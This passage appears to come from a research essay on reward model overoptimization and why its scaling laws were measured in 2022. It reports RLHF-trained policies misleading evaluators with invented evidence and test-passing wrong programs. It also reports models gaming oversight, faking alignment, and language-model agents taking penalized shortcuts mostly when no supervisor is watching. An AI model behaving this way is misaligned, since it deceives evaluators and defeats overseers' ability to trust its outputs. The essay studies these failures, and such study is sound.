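*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the last step directly, using tasks with known correct answers to compare the training reward, how often people approved of the output and how often it was correct.

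One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

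Wen and colleagues used PPO to train the policies, which had about 7 billion parameters. People then evaluated outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. They had 3 minutes for a question and 10 for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
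|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

This would look to the developer like a successful training run, not overoptimization, on a graph with human approval as the goal, because approval rises with the proxy. A gold model that perfectly imitated these evaluators would give the same misleading result. Correctness did not fall, so even a graph of the true goal would show only a lack of progress.

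The trained policies made errors that were harder to notice. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program, but only the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

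After training, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, since the same training procedure worked with a better one.

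The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which few people can read carefully in 3 minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. The gap between label and intent therefore depends partly on how much effort a developer pays for. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so their results don't show how quickly the gap would shrink with more of either.

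In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model's answers to legal questions sound more professional but lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The researchers scored both accuracy and style automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new answers would have fooled a lawyer.

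### Policies that aim at the grader

None of these results requires a policy to know anything about the people or models that grade it. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more probable, whatever the reason for their scores, so a policy can learn to write longer answers simply because the reward model scores them higher. In adversarial failure, by contrast, an agent uses its knowledge of the proxy to serve different aims. To fail this way, a policy would have to represent how its grader works, predict what the grader will notice and choose its answer accordingly.

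Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture this, because they considered their models too weak for such strategies. They did not test that assumption, but it is plausible because their policies were small and wrote only single answers to prompts. The policies could learn little about the grader except through its scores, and they had no way to interfere with it.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws might break down once models become capable enough. If a policy begins to act on a model of its grader, it has a new way to raise the proxy score, and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to earlier data may not apply. They thought this might happen abruptly, in which case smooth curves from weaker models would not predict it.

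It can be hard to tell from behavior alone which kind of failure has occurred. Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the policy passed those tests without representing the evaluators at all, because the reward favored programs that handled simple inputs and people also tend to test simple inputs.

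Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than chance. The policy may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have been detecting the wrong sign.

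*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* separates policies that exaggerate surface features, such as length, from policies that treat the evaluator as something to manipulate. It reports recent evidence that the first can lead to the second. Models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts later gamed their oversight in other situations, and some hid their intentions or appeared to accept training while preserving their earlier behavior. In some cases this persisted through later safety training. The survey suggests that these models learned a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator, distinct from doing the task. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't show how common such behavior is in ordinary training.

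If capable models do behave this way, a gold reward model can't measure the problem. It scores each answer it is given, but the policy may answer differently when no one is scoring. Suppose a policy recognizes 90% of tests, answers well whenever it recognizes one and answers badly otherwise. Its success rate would be 90% in testing but could be close to zero in ordinary use. The KL distance has the same weakness if researchers estimate it only from answers to test prompts.

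A gold standard for adversarial failure would have to measure the policy's behavior when it can't detect that it is being tested, or at least compare its behavior when it detects a test with its behavior when it doesn't. It would also need a record of what happened that the policy can't alter, such as the results of hidden tests run on a separate computer. A second neural network would be a poor substitute because a policy that can predict one grader's mistakes may be able to predict another's, especially if both graders come from the same model family.

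Researchers would also need to separate a policy's knowledge of its grader from habits it acquired in training. One option is to change what the policy can learn about its grader without training it further. If the policy reads that the grader now prefers short answers, it should keep writing long ones if it only has a habit of doing so, but shorten them if it acts on a model of its grader. Researchers would have to check that a policy that changed its answers wasn't treating the information as an instruction. They would then have to repeat the experiment with increasingly capable policies, because the 2022 curves have the amount of optimization on the horizontal axis, and this failure may depend more on what the policy can work out.

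## Whether the measurement needed a substitute for human labels

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because human labels are expensive, fitting a law takes many measurements, and each measurement takes many labels when effects are small. If this is right, the laws could not have been fitted without a substitute for human judges. But some measurements were possible without one, since other researchers at OpenAI had measured a curve with people two years earlier.

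If this is right, researchers needed a substitute for human judges before they could fit the scaling laws. But others at OpenAI had already measured an overoptimization curve using human judges two years earlier, so not every measurement required a substitute.

### A curve measured with people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They wanted to know how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO to train policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

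Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people's preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall, but in this earlier experiment people judged the summaries.

The most heavily optimized policy that Stiennon and colleagues give samples from was about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post complaining about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the other samples follow the same pattern, including the misspellings, whatever the post was about.

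The error bars on the curve show one standard error. Stiennon and colleagues don't state how many comparisons lie behind each point, but their list of training data for the next reward model indicates the scale. It includes labelers' comparisons of the original summaries with those from three policies optimized against the same 1.3-billion-parameter model: 981 for the policy at 3.8 nats, 215 for the one at 9.4 and 208 for the one at 19. With that many comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the first policy and about 3.5 for the other two, which is precise enough to show a large decline but not to locate the peak.

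They also used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries, or 6.6 nats, against three reward models and ROUGE. ROUGE is a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. According to the labelers, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. Human labels had thus already produced a small family of curves, which were enough to distinguish a crude proxy from better ones, although Stiennon and colleagues did not fit a formula to any of them.

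### How many labels a family of curves takes

The following arithmetic is only illustrative. If people prefer a policy's answers with probability $p$, the standard error of the win rate after $m$ independent comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Getting a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons when $p$ is near 0.5. Measuring 8 reward models at 10 distances each would take 200,000. The data set that Stiennon and colleagues released contains 64,832 comparisons, including those they used for training.

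Whether researchers need that much precision depends on what they want to find out. Suppose people prefer one policy's summaries to the original ones 60% of the time, and a heavily overoptimized policy's only 20% of the time. About 23 comparisons per policy would make this difference three times its standard error. If the win rates are 60% and 58%, as they might be on either side of the peak, reaching the same threshold takes about 10,800 comparisons per policy. The premise that effects are small holds near the peak but not far beyond it.

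Disagreement between labelers makes small effects even harder to measure. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance is about 17%. A true difference of 3 percentage points then appears as only 2, and detecting it takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons. Combining the choices of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

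Choosing between two formulas also takes high precision. In the earlier best-of-n illustration, the best-of-n formula predicts a gold score of 1.16 at n = 60,000, while a logarithmic curve through the same earlier points predicts 1.36. If people choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1, these scores correspond to win rates of about 70% and 73% over the starting policy. That gap is more than three standard errors with 2,500 comparisons but only about one with 250, which is too few to tell which formula is right.

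Once researchers know the formula, they need far fewer labels, because every point on a curve helps determine the same coefficients. For example, people might make 250 comparisons per reward model at each of ten distances, from $d = 1$ to $d = 10$. Under the reinforcement learning formula with $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta$ near 0.3, the difference in $\beta$ between two reward models would then have a standard error of less than 0.01, if all the models share the same $\alpha$. A change in $\beta$ from 0.35 to 0.30, which would double the KL distance of the peak, would be easy to detect. Eight reward models would take only 20,000 comparisons.

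This saving depends on knowing that the reward models share an $\alpha$. If each has its own, the standard error rises to about 0.04, nearly as large as the change. Gao and colleagues had to measure the curves to discover that they could use a single $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning, so they needed much more data than a group that only wanted to check the law.

A gold reward model also has the advantage of returning a score instead of a choice. Under the same assumptions as before, about 350 gold scores estimate a policy's average as precisely as 2,500 human comparisons estimate its win rate. The best-of-n measurements used far more than 350 scores, because the pooled estimator needs one for every answer in the pool. A single prompt with 60,000 answers takes almost as many judgments as there are in the whole summarization data set. With human judges, the researchers would have had to give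 up this estimator or use it on much smaller pools.

### What the labels cost

The time a label takes depends mostly on what the person has to look at. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Human labels were not a serious expense in that work. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in the same training run.

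Comparing summaries is much slower. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which helped reveal ambiguities. They report that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours." If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average. At that speed, 200,000 comparisons would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

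At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues assumed, this would cost at least $45,000. At the price that Dubois and colleagues reported in 2023 for comparing answers to instructions, $300 per thousand comparisons, it would cost $60,000. These are rough figures for different tasks, and neither includes the researchers' time. Human labelers need supervision that a fixed gold model does not. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, regularly checked their work, and repeated one type of comparison in most batches to detect gradual changes in their standards.

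Tens of thousands of dollars is a lot to spend on one graph, but a company training models as large as GPT-3 could have afforded it. The labels also had competing uses. Stiennon and colleagues left out a comparison with models trained on an equivalent amount of human-written demonstrations because the demonstrations would have been too expensive to collect.

Judging by an earlier project, OpenAI could afford enough human labels in 2019 for several good curves, but not for a grid of 80 points. In that project, Ziegler and colleagues compared two models by asking three people about each of 1,024 texts, for a total of 3,072 judgments. Their main results for the style and summarization tasks contain 29 such comparisons, or about 89,000 judgments, not counting training labels. If each judgment had concerned a different text, 3,072 of them would have given a standard error of about 0.9 percentage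 points. At the precision assumed above, 89,000 judgments could therefore have supplied nearly ten points on the curve for each of three reward models.

Even that grid would not have measured how much results vary between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues considered this variation the largest source of uncertainty, but they had no estimate of it, so they left the error bars off one of their graphs. Their summarization policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, and they suspected noise. They also noted that repeating a training run with new human labels is expensive. Training each policy three times would raise the illustrative total from 200,000 comparisons to 600,000.

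### Synthetic judges before 2022

In practice, measuring a broad, precise family of curves therefore requires a cheap substitute for human labels, but researchers had been using such substitutes for years before 2022.

In most reinforcement learning benchmarks, a program already calculates the true reward. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from the system they were training and used it to generate synthetic answers to the system's queries about which of two clips was better. The answer was always the clip with the higher true reward. Gao and colleagues later labeled pairs of answers in the same way. Christiano and colleagues, writing in 2017, cite work from 2012 that had already used synthetic feedback.

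The synthetic judge made it possible to repeat experiments. In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues averaged five training runs for each number of synthetic labels, but did only a single run with human labels. They also used synthetic labels to find out which parts of their method mattered. In one test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned nothing about the agent's later behavior. In the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The policy was exploiting an outdated proxy, and the true reward was available to measure how much performance suffered.

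Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, came even closer to the 2022 experiment. They used synthetic judges in most of their experiments, on nine Atari games. Normally they kept updating the reward model as the agent learned, but in one test they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent learned to exploit loopholes in the frozen model. They plotted both scores over the course of training, and the reward model's score rose while the actual game score plummeted.

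This experiment had a goal that a computer could calculate, a proxy trained on labels derived from that goal, and a policy that optimized the fixed proxy for too long. It was published in the same year as Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. But the graph shows only one training run per game and doesn't show how far the policy had moved, and Ibarz and colleagues didn't fit a formula. In other experiments, they varied the number of labels from about 1,100 to 6,800 and deliberately added labeling errors. Combining those variations with frozen reward models would have produced a family of overoptimization curves and required only more computing time.

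Their conclusion suggests why they didn't do this. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that collecting feedback throughout training effectively prevented it. They treated overoptimization as a fault to avoid, and to measure how it grows they would have had to deliberately keep using a method they had just advised against.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the synthetic judge to language models in 2019. Their "mock" labeler was a small classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote continuations of book passages, and the labeler always chose the continuation it scored as more positive. They trained a reward model on these choices and then optimized the policy against it.

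They wanted to know how many choices the method needed. With 20,000 to 60,000, the policy's text scored nearly as high on the classifier as when they optimized the classifier directly. They repeated these runs with five random seeds, which would have been expensive if people had made the choices. In a separate graph, they plotted the classifier's score against KL distance for policies trained directly on the classifier, and compared these scores with an estimate of the best possible score at each distance.

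The two parts of this work contain nearly everything the 2022 measurement needed: a fixed model that defined the goal, a reward model trained on its choices, and a graph with KL distance on the horizontal axis. But Ziegler and colleagues never asked at what distance optimizing the learned reward model would begin to lower the classifier's score. In the experiment with learned reward models, they adjusted the KL penalty to keep the policy at around 8 nats. They could have answered the question by removing the penalty and continuing to record the classifier's score, although it is unclear whether the score would have fallen.

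The classifier measured only positive sentiment. Without a KL penalty, policies trained for positive sentiment wrote strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily," and a curve based on the classifier would have missed the loss of meaning. Labelers also preferred a policy trained on human choices to one trained with the classifier in 77% of cases. A reward model trained on human judgments of many kinds of answers is a better substitute for human labels, though it also misses some flaws. A narrow goal can still be useful for studying how a proxy fails against a defined goal, just as a game score is.

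### Labels that OpenAI had already paid for

The gold reward model of 2022 still relied on human labels, but it reused the InstructGPT rankings, so the labels added no cost to the new experiment.

OpenAI could have reused labels in this way in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues had trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. They could have used one of the largest models to label new pairs, trained smaller models on those labels and measured how each performed under optimization. Gao and colleagues did essentially this two years later. The 2020 project examined overoptimization in only a few reward models, using human judgments.

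In 2021, WebGPT used a second reward model in place of human labels to choose a good value of n, but it didn't vary the reward model systematically.

The cost of human labels is therefore a good explanation for why the 2022 experiment used a gold model, but a poor one for why no one had done the experiment sooner. Having people judge its pools of 60,000 answers would have been impractical, and choosing a formula from a large family of curves would have taken several times as many labels as a major project used. But researchers could have afforded human labels for a single curve earlier. For a family of curves, they could have used synthetic judges, which had been in regular use since at least 2017. They mostly used these judges to find out how few human labels a training method needed, probably because getting the method to work was more urgent.

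## Whether the measurement needed large reward models

Cheap synthetic judges existed years before 2022, but the gold reward model also had 6 billion parameters, and researchers may have had to wait for models that large. They may have needed large models to see overoptimization, or to fit a formula to it. A weaker possibility is that developers would have learned little about training language models from a formula fitted in a smaller setting.

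### Overoptimization in tiny networks

Networks far too small to process language can exploit a flawed reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each task, the agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise laps and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow. In another task, it earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and it can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

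Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on each task for a million steps. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. With such small inputs, that amounts to tens of thousands of parameters, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the gold model had. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth in the boat race and to stand in the bucket, so they earned high rewards but performed badly.

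The designers wrote those rewards by hand, but a learned reward can fail in an equally simple setting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a tomato task in which the true reward counts each tomato only once. The reward model was trained on 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the run that visited more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every entry into a tomato's cell. The agent then stayed at a single tomato. A reward model that always scores longer answers higher fails in much the same way.

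Overoptimization also appeared without large models in 2018, when Atari agents exploited frozen reward models. Ibarz and colleagues had used a convolutional network for the reward model and trained it on a few thousand pairs of clips.

### Measurements in simulators

Nine months before the gold-model experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and recorded the true reward.

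| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as the policy grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Highway traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Rewards high speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
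| Epidemic response | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic response | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari game Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

When the proxy rewarded high speed, small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the merging cars couldn't get onto the highway.

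In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even after training, so these failures did not require a proxy unrelated to the goal. Longer training also produced the familiar rise and fall in true reward in the Atari game when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. The table shows no decline for this kind of flaw as networks grew, so the result depended on whether they varied training time or network size.

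Pan and colleagues didn't fit a formula, but they could have tried, because they had curves of true reward against network size. Their proxies were short handwritten expressions rather than reward models. Two years later, Karwowski and colleagues proposed a way to quantify overoptimization and applied it to many small environments. Fitting some law of overoptimization therefore doesn't require a large reward model.

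### How small a reward model for language can be

Reward models for language have a higher minimum size. Gao and colleagues left out two models with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was close to chance and which did not follow the trend of the others. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

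The minimum size fits an earlier trend surprisingly well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That project's 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person. If that means about 70%, extending the trend to smaller models gives 50%, the accuracy of guessing, at about 3 million parameters. The match is partly luck, because the two projects used different tasks and labels, and accuracy probably levels off as it approaches chance.

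The minimum amount of data is less certain. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold with much less data than small ones. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues thought it might be peculiar to their setup. Aouad and colleagues later used newer proxies with at least 600 million parameters and found a smooth trend that started at only 600 comparisons. Simpler tasks also need less data. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with about 1,000 comparisons that beat imitation of human players in seven of nine Atari games.

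The experiment also needed a gold model that the proxies could not copy perfectly. A gold model twice the size of the largest proxy makes this likely, but a proxy trained on too few labels can be wrong about a gold model of any size. In their 2019 experiment with a mock labeler, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier with about 19 million parameters, not counting its word embeddings, to supply labels for a 124-million-parameter reward model. Although the classifier was smaller, the reward model still needed tens of thousands of labels to predict its choices well.

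A small gold model, however, would have made it hard to study the effect of proxy size. With enough data, a proxy larger than the gold model might copy it almost exactly, and making the proxy even larger would then change nothing. Human judgment is richer than any reward model of 2022, so a gold model that stands in for human judges should be richer than its proxies.

The gold model's size also limits the range of proxy sizes. In 2022 the largest proxy was 1,000 times the size of the smallest, which is enough to recognize a logarithmic trend. Suppose the smallest proxy stays the same and the largest can have at most half as many parameters as the gold model. With the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 as the gold model, the largest proxy could have been about 130 times the size of the smallest. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model of 2020, it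 could have been more than 2,000 times the size.

Only the gold model was large, and OpenAI had trained a reward model twice its size by September 2020. The rest of the experiment could be small. Proxies with only a few million parameters followed the trend, and Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter proxy to study the effects of data quantity and policy size. Wolf and colleagues later observed overoptimization with a 410-million-parameter policy.

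### Whether a law from a small environment would have carried over

A formula fitted to Atari games or simulated traffic in 2018 would probably not have described language models. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning followed different formulas in 2022 even with the same policy and the same proxies. An experiment with a different task, training algorithm and type of network would have been even less likely to produce the same formula, let alone the same coefficients.

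The effect of policy size also differed between the simulators and the 2022 language-model experiments. Pan and colleagues often found that larger policies did worse on the true reward. In the 2022 experiments, the larger language model did better, peaked no sooner, and moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of training steps. One plausible reason is that the simulated agents learned everything from the flawed reward, so a larger network was mainly better at exploiting it, whereas a larger language model starts with better answers. A developer who relied on the simulators would have wrongly expected a larger policy to do worse in the 2022 setting, though later results for language models conflict.

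KL distance might not have worked as a measure of optimization in the simulators either. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by their distance from a trusted one. One of their measures was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages two KL divergences. They calculated how often a bad policy would be further from the trusted policy than an acceptable one would, with 50% expected by chance. Using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, the result was 89% in one traffic task, but only 53% for the proxy that rewards speed and 45% for the epidemic task. These results are not directly comparable to the 2022 curves, which follow one policy through training, because Pan and colleagues compared separately trained policies of different sizes.

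The abrupt drops in the simulators' results are a weaker objection. A single simulated environment resembles a single prompt, and the 2022 gold scores were not smooth on single prompts either. Averaging over many environments might have smoothed the simulators' results too. But Pan and colleagues took the drops as a warning that extrapolating trends is not enough to make a system safe, and that warning also applies to smooth averages. Gao and colleagues cite these results and suggest that adversarial failure might break their own trends in a similar way.

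Recent results from the 2017 gridworlds show that the outcome depends heavily on the agent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports runs of language-model agents in the same tasks. In one task, the hidden score always subtracts 30 points for taking a shortcut, but the visible reward penalizes it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The agents' average hidden score was 13.5 points below their visible reward, which implies that they took the shortcut in about 90% of unsupervised episodes. In another task, the hidden score subtracts 10 points for pushing a box into a corner. The gap there was 9.5 points, so the agents apparently did this nearly every time.

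The small networks of 2017 also failed these two tasks. But in the boat race, where the small networks stepped back and forth, the language-model agents had hidden scores of about 48. The hidden score is clockwise movement minus counterclockwise movement, so stepping back and forth would have scored close to zero. The kinds of loopholes carry over between types of agent better than the behavior does, and a fitted curve depends on the behavior.

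The method would have carried over, along with the general finding that performance on the goal rises and then falls. The formulas might not have. Gao and colleagues wrote that their results are valuable mainly to the extent that they reflect general phenomena, and they reported only that curves in the WebGPT setting looked similar. A law with numbers that matter for language models had to be measured on language models, but they did not have to be models that were new in 2022.

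### The ingredients in order of date

The measurement also drew on the practice of fitting scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020) described how a language model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power increase. Gao and colleagues cite this work as an example of how well such laws can predict the properties of language models.

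| Date | What became available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | A synthetic judge for training deep reward models | Christiano and colleagues |
| November 2017 | Small tasks with a hidden score beside the visible reward | Leike and colleagues |
| December 2017 to March 2018 | The taxonomy | Manheim and Garrabrant |
| November 2018 | A graph of true and predicted scores for a frozen reward model | Ibarz and colleagues |
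| September 2019 | A pretrained language model, a synthetic judge and KL distance in one project | Ziegler and colleagues |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws for language models | Kaplan and colleagues |
| September 2020 | A curve measured with people, and reward models of seven sizes | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 2021 | The pooled estimator for best-of-n | WebGPT |
| Early 2022 | A good reward model for many kinds of instructions | Ouyang and colleagues |
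| October 19, 2022 | The gold-model experiment | Gao and colleagues |

The general reward model came last, and the experiment followed within months, which is the best evidence that researchers were waiting for that model. A gold model that can judge answers to almost any instruction makes the result relevant to the assistants companies were beginning to build. A scaling law for summaries of Reddit posts would have been easier to dismiss as a special case.

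But InstructGPT also turned RLHF from a research method into a way of making products, which gave developers a more urgent, practical reason to ask how far they could optimize a reward model. Because this reason arose at the same time as large reward models became available, the dates alone can't show which of the two led to the measurement.

### Whether the question or the people were missing

By September 2020, OpenAI lacked only the last two ingredients, the pooled estimator and a general reward model. The estimator is a short formula that someone could have derived whenever they needed it. OpenAI could therefore have measured a scaling law for summaries two years before anyone published one for instructions.

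The order of the experiments also suggests that nobody had been asking the question. If technical means had been the obstacle, the small measurements, which needed little compute, should have come first, soon after 2017, and the large ones later. Instead, Pan and colleagues published theirs in January 2022, and Karwowski and colleagues published in 2024, after the language-model experiment. Some of Pan and colleagues' simulators were new, but the Atari game was not.

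Two groups also described the same gap within a year. Pan and colleagues wrote that reward hacking was widely observed but had not been studied systematically. Gao and colleagues said much the same of overoptimization and attributed the gap to the cost of human labels. That doesn't explain the gap in simulators, where calculating the true reward takes almost no compute. Steinhardt's request for research proposals, *Measuring and forecasting risks*, argues for measuring risks from machine learning systematically, to understand them and encourage progress. Steinhardt was also one of the three researchers behind Pan and colleagues' simulator study, which was the kind of work the request called for.

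It is harder to argue that the right people were missing, because the field had people who knew the methods well and had seen the failure themselves. John Schulman, one of the three researchers who ran the 2022 experiment, was the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. Jacob Hilton, another of the three, had worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT. Jan Leike, whom the three thank for discussion and feedback, co-wrote the 2017 papers on human preferences and gridworlds and the 2018 paper on Atari. Filan (2023) introduces Leike in the podcast interview *24* as having spent four years at DeepMind on RLHF and related methods before joining OpenAI in early 2021.

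It is more plausible to argue only that few of these people had time to study a failure for its own sake while the method still barely worked. By October 2022, OpenAI was recruiting specifically for this kind of research. Gao, who announced the results from the account leogao, used it to invite applications from people interested in combining alignment theory with experiments on large language models.

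The better explanation for the delay between 2020 and 2022 is that nobody had asked the question. For the period before 2019, the lack of suitable language models is enough to explain why nobody had a scaling law for them, but not why nobody tried to fit one to Atari games.

### What the taxonomy contributed

Researchers could measure overoptimization without the taxonomy. The gridworlds came out a month before Garrabrant's post. Pan and colleagues don't cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, and they use their own scheme, which sorts proxies by whether the designer gave the right considerations the wrong weights, measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right quantity in too small an area. This scheme describes how a proxy comes to be wrong, and it was more useful for building test cases than Garrabrant's four mechanisms would have been.

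The design of the 2022 experiment came from RLHF practice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which Hilton and Gao published six months earlier, starts with the problem of optimizing objectives that are costly to measure. It quotes the popular wording of Goodhart's law but does not mention the taxonomy. When a reader of the later summary post asked why the researchers had chosen KL divergence, the reply was that they had mostly used it "just because this is what prior works use." The researchers found their formulas by trying different curves on the data.

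The paper introduces the taxonomy in the discussion, after the results, where Gao and colleagues call it one useful taxonomy and go through its four categories. In the summary post, leogao describes "initial correspondences" between the categories and the terms of the formulas, and suspects that there are deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas. This suggests that the formulas were not derived from the taxonomy. The paper's introduction also describes influence in the opposite direction, with experiments helping to develop theoretical models of Goodhart's law.

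The first argument for a larger contribution is the shared vocabulary. Manheim and Garrabrant open their abstract with failure modes of "overoptimization" and describe a metric used so heavily "that further optimization is ineffective or harmful." That description is close to what the 2022 experiment measured. The word alone doesn't prove influence, since *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had also used "over-optimization" for the result of pushing a reward model or an automatic metric too far.

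The researchers also used the taxonomy's idea of regressional failure as the starting point for their proof that well-behaved independent noise cannot make the gold score fall. Without the distinction between regressional and extremal failure, they might have blamed the whole decline on noise.

The taxonomy also let *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* turn its algebra for retraining into a prediction about causes: retraining should reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure. The paper uses the category of adversarial failure for the possibility that more capable models might manipulate a proxy, which its experiment could not show. For this idea, it cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote.

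Both readings are partly right. The taxonomy had little visible effect on what Gao and colleagues measured, but it affected what they concluded and what they thought still needed testing. An experiment built around the taxonomy might instead have added independent noise of known variance to the gold score and optimized a policy against the sum, which would produce regressional failure alone. Comparing that curve with the one for a learned proxy would show how much of the lost gain comes from noise. Gao and colleagues report no such run, although they already had a gold model and would have needed no new labels or reward model.
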